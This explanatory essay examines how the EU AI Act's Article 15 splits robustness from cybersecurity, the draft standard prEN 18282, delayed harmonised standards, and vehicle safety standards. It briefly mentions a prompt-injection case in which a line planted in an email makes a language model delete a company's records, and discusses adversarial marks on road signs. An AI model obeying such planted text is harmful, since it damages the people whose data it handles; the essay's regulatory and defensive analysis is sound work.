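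For a hospital program that looks for tumours in tissue images, a new scanner that changes the colours falls under paragraph 4, and a person who alters an image to hide a tumour falls under paragraph 5. Loan applicants who move money between accounts to raise their score are harder to place. They want to change the output, but the lender invited them to apply, so it is doubtful that they are "unauthorised". If they are not, paragraph 4 may still require the lender's model to handle their behaviour, because it covers problems that arise from interaction with people.

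The wording is stricter for accidents than for attacks. Nolte and colleagues point out that systems must be "as resilient as possible" to accidents but only "resilient" to attacks. They suggest this is because providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market, have more control over faults than over attackers. This explanation fits a worn sensor better than fog, which no company controls, although a company can estimate how often fog occurs and test for it.

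Other articles make both duties less strict. The required level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, and the provider may leave an acceptable amount of risk. The provider also has to balance the requirements against each other, because protection against attacks can weaken protection against accidents. Adversarial training, for example, made Ford and colleagues' network much less accurate in dense fog. A provider who used it to comply with paragraph 5 would need to check that the system still complied with paragraph 4.

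The Act regulates whole systems, while most research tests single models. Nolte and colleagues interpret Article 15 as requiring providers to assess each component and then combine the results. The combined figure can be misleading if components fail together, for example when fog obscures three cameras at once.

The Act requires providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, that pose a "systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity and carry out adversarial testing, but Nolte and colleagues found no matching duty to make these models robust to noise or distribution shift. The cybersecurity duty is relevant if a saboteur plants a line in an email that makes such a model delete a company's records, but not if a customer innocently pastes the same line from an old manual. Article 15 may still apply in the customer's case if the model is part of a high-risk system.

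### The conflict with the Cybersecurity Act

The EU Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which created a framework for certifying the security of digital products, uses a broader idea of cybersecurity than the AI Act does. It defines a cyber threat as any potential circumstance, event or action that could harm network and information systems, their users or other people. This definition covers both a flood in a server room and a break-in. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the AI Act "artificially splits" the concept by moving unintentional causes to robustness.

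The conflict affects certificates. Under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, a high-risk system with a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, to the extent that the certificate covers them. Suppose the certifier of the tumour program tested its protection against break-ins and accidental data loss. If "cybersecurity" means only protection against attacks, only the break-in tests count, and the provider has to demonstrate robustness separately, even though the data-loss tests are evidence of it.

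If "cybersecurity" instead means what it does in the Cybersecurity Act, the data-loss tests also count. But then accidents fall under both paragraphs of Article 15, and two duties of differing strictness would apply to a flood. Nolte and colleagues think Article 42(2) supports this broader meaning, which makes the AI Act's own division hard to maintain.

The words "in so far as" limit the practical harm. If the certifier never tested the model on images altered to cause errors, the certificate creates no presumption about adversarial examples, whichever meaning is correct. A hospital that buys a certified program therefore needs to know what the certifier tested.

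### The draft standard prEN 18282

Article 15 contains no test methods or pass marks. The EU leaves these to harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The law presumes that a system built to such a standard meets the requirements the standard covers. Two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, released a draft standard for paragraph 5, prEN 18282, in May 2026.

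The draft defines cybersecurity for AI systems as the work needed to make them resilient against attempts by "malicious third parties" to alter their behaviour or compromise their security. This wording comes from a recital of the AI Act, but Article 15 itself uses "unauthorised". A hobbyist who probes a lender's model out of curiosity and without permission is unauthorised but not malicious. The draft's introduction also uses "unauthorized", so a company could cite the draft for either interpretation.

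The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with "a small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input" that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. This definition doesn't mention an attacker, so a picture with one dead pixel would qualify if the pixel made the model misread a sign. The example and note below the definition do imply an attacker, since they refer to manipulating image recognition and to "carefully crafting or selecting" inputs. The definition also leaves out large changes, which many realistic attackers can make. The draft covers these under "model evasion", defined as an attack that alters the system's correct behaviour on certain inputs.

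Its definition of a cybersecurity incident does not depend on intent either. An incident is an event that compromises, or could compromise, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the system or its assets, and integrity means accuracy and completeness. Black stripes from a worn sensor make a picture inaccurate, so they would arguably count as an incident even though the standard is about malicious third parties. This helps people responding to a failure, who can record an incident before they know its cause, but it is less helpful to a company that wants to know whether the standard covers sensor faults.

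The draft takes the provider through a sequence of tasks: describe the system's circumstances, identify vulnerabilities and threats, decide which risks are relevant, choose measures, test them and document the results. For adversarial attacks and model evasion, it has separate clauses on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control them. The clause on adversarial testing has four parts:

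- general requirements;
- identification of the relevant attacks;
- design and execution of the tests;
- assumptions about what the attacker knows.

Other clauses cover red-team testing (in which testers act as attackers), acceptance criteria and the events that trigger a new test. The free sample of the draft gives only the headings of all these clauses, and it is unclear from the heading on attacker knowledge whether testers must assume a white-box attacker. DIN, the German standards body, sells the full text with the requirements from €149.80.

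According to its introduction, the draft does not guarantee protection against all attacks. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another and justify the choice in the technical documentation. This approach is realistic, given how many published defences have failed, but a lot depends on how closely somebody examines the justification.

The draft covers only vulnerabilities that are specific to AI and leaves the rest to conventional security standards. Nolte and colleagues suggest identifying these vulnerabilities by asking whether they would disappear if rules written by people replaced the AI model. A stolen password would still be a problem, so it is not specific to AI. Marks that make a model read a stop sign as a speed limit are specific to AI if hand-written rules would read the sign correctly. But different marks might mislead those rules, so the answer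 depends on which rules one imagines.

### Where the standards and deadlines stand

On 7 May 2026, the draft entered its enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment and vote. The catalogue entry for prEN 18282 forecasts publication on 12 January 2027. To save time, CEN and CENELEC have allowed AI standards to skip the final vote if the enquiry result is positive. Comments from the enquiry are then deferred to the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If prEN 18282 skips the final vote, an objection to its definition of an adversarial example will not change the first edition.

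The robustness standard is further behind. DIN earlier listed accuracy and robustness together as Part 2 of the planned AI trustworthiness framework series. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* now lists transparency as Part 2, and accuracy has become Part 4. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* now lists robustness as Part 5, a project that began on 4 August 2026. Article 15 uses its stricter wording for robustness, but providers will probably wait longer for a standard on it.

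The first standard supporting the Act, EN 18286, appeared in October 2026. It covers quality management, the procedures a company uses to control how it develops and maintains its AI systems. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists the other standards as still under development, after the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

These delays helped postpone the legal duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment to the AI Act, lists the late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. Article 15 and the other high-risk requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed the Commission to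 be more open about how the standards are developed, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### One general standard or a list for each field

A single standard for all high-risk systems cannot name every perturbation that matters for tumour images, loan applications and exam marking. Tamponi and colleagues therefore propose a separate list of perturbations for each field, while general standards would still supply the shared terms and principles. Each list would link perturbations to their causes, possible remedies, and the uses, data and models they affect. Standards bodies would also maintain a collection of tests and benchmarks, and companies could propose additions to it between official updates.

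Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of medical image classifiers. In one, researchers tested a model that detects kidney cancer in tissue images against six kinds of attack, each at three strengths. In the other, researchers trained a model to find signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tested it on American X-rays. Tamponi and colleagues take this to show that similar systems can need very different tests.

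The comparison shows which tests two teams chose, but their systems may have needed others. Models for tissue images can also lose accuracy at a new hospital, as in the WILDS tumour task, and somebody could also alter a chest X-ray. A list for medical imaging might therefore be most useful for prompting each team to consider the other's test.

*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), recommends a small number of core requirements that apply across sectors, with additions for particular sectors or types of system where necessary. The JRC doubts that a standard could list every technique for robustness or prescribe how to measure it in every system. It prefers standards that set criteria for choosing measures and conditions for testing them. General requirements also cover new kinds of product before anyone has written a list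 for their field.

They also need fewer documents, which matters when the existing ones are late. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité reports 35 standards under development in the European committee for AI. Separate lists for medicine, credit, education and policing would add to that work, and each would need experts who know both the field and machine learning.

Tamponi and colleagues reply that standards can hardly be both general and precise enough to apply to a specific system, as the JRC wants. They add that the Commission's formal request for standards allows specifications for particular fields. Windmann and colleagues' research on sensor faults partly supports them, since the most damaging fault differed between fields. But it also differed between tasks within a single field, so a company that uses a field's list would still have to test its own system.

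The two proposals are compatible. A general standard could require every provider to write down the perturbations it considered and justify any it left out. If a field has its own list, providers in that field would start from it.

### Three standards for road vehicles

Carmakers already work with a more detailed division. Article 15 does not apply directly to a road-sign camera in a car, because the AI Act puts vehicle approval in a group of product laws that mostly keep their own rules. EU lawmakers must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when they write new vehicle rules. The 2026 amendment moved machinery into the same group (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*), and the Commission must now write the high-risk requirements into machinery law.

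Three international standards for vehicles each cover different causes of danger. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, meaning hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often the relevant driving situation occurs, and how well people could control the outcome. For the most serious class, the standard's target is fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours.

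A target of that kind does not suit a camera that works as designed but misreads signs. If the camera misses 1.28% of stop signs and the car passes one sign an hour, the camera will miss one about every 78 hours without any part breaking. ISO 21448 covers such hazards, which come from the limits of the intended function, such as a sensor that cannot see through fog, as well as misuse that the maker can reasonably foresee. Under the standard, engineers look for situations that trigger dangerous behaviour, including previously unknown ones. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats.

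ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity. Engineers identify what an attacker might damage, rate the harm, and rate how feasible each attack is. One of its methods for rating feasibility considers the time, expertise, equipment, opportunity and knowledge of the product that an attack requires. Of the three standards, ISO/SAE 21434 comes closest to what security researchers call a threat model.

Here is a plausible way to assign the road-sign camera's five problems:

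| Trouble | ISO 26262: malfunctions | ISO 21448: limits of the intended function | ISO/SAE 21434: attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | No | Yes | No |
| Dropped pixel columns | Yes, if a part is defective | No | Yes, if someone tampered with the data link |
| Foreign sign design | Possibly, if developers failed to meet a written requirement | Yes, if the requirements left that country out | No |
| Joke sticker | No | Yes, as a foreseeable condition of signs | No |
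| Chosen marks | No | No, because it excludes attacks | Yes, if a misread sign counts as a security breach |

Marks that an attacker chooses are the least settled case. An attacker can paint a sign without touching the car's electronics or altering any message inside the car. A security team that concentrates on networks and software might therefore leave the problem to the perception team, which could reply that ISO 21448 excludes attacks. Each team would have followed its own standard, and nobody would have searched for the marks that mislead the model.

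The fraudster who waits for fog before staging a collision is easy to miss for a similar reason. The perception team may judge the camera by its average miss rate, which is far lower than its miss rate in fog. The security team has no altered sign or hacked device to investigate. To find this case, somebody has to ask how an attacker could exploit the limits that the perception team has already recorded.

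The feasibility ratings can also be misleading if engineers rate a white-box attack as hard because the model's internals are secret. An attacker may be able to buy the car and extract the model, or train a substitute model, design marks that fool it, and try them on the real camera. The rating should reflect the easiest of these routes.

Some problems fall under more than one standard. If the written requirements include French signs and the developers forget to train on them, the omission resembles a development fault, which ISO 26262 also covers. If the requirements never mention France, the resulting model is the same, but the problem falls under ISO 21448. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification from 2024, adapts both safety standards to machine learning, so it is a natural place to settle such cases.

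Black stripes in a camera image may come from a malfunction or an attack, so the safety team and the security team may both analyse them. This overlap is useful if the teams compare their assumptions. The safety team may rely on three cameras because three independent cameras rarely fail at the same time. That argument fails if an intruder can reach all three through the same update server, and the security team is more likely to know whether that is possible.
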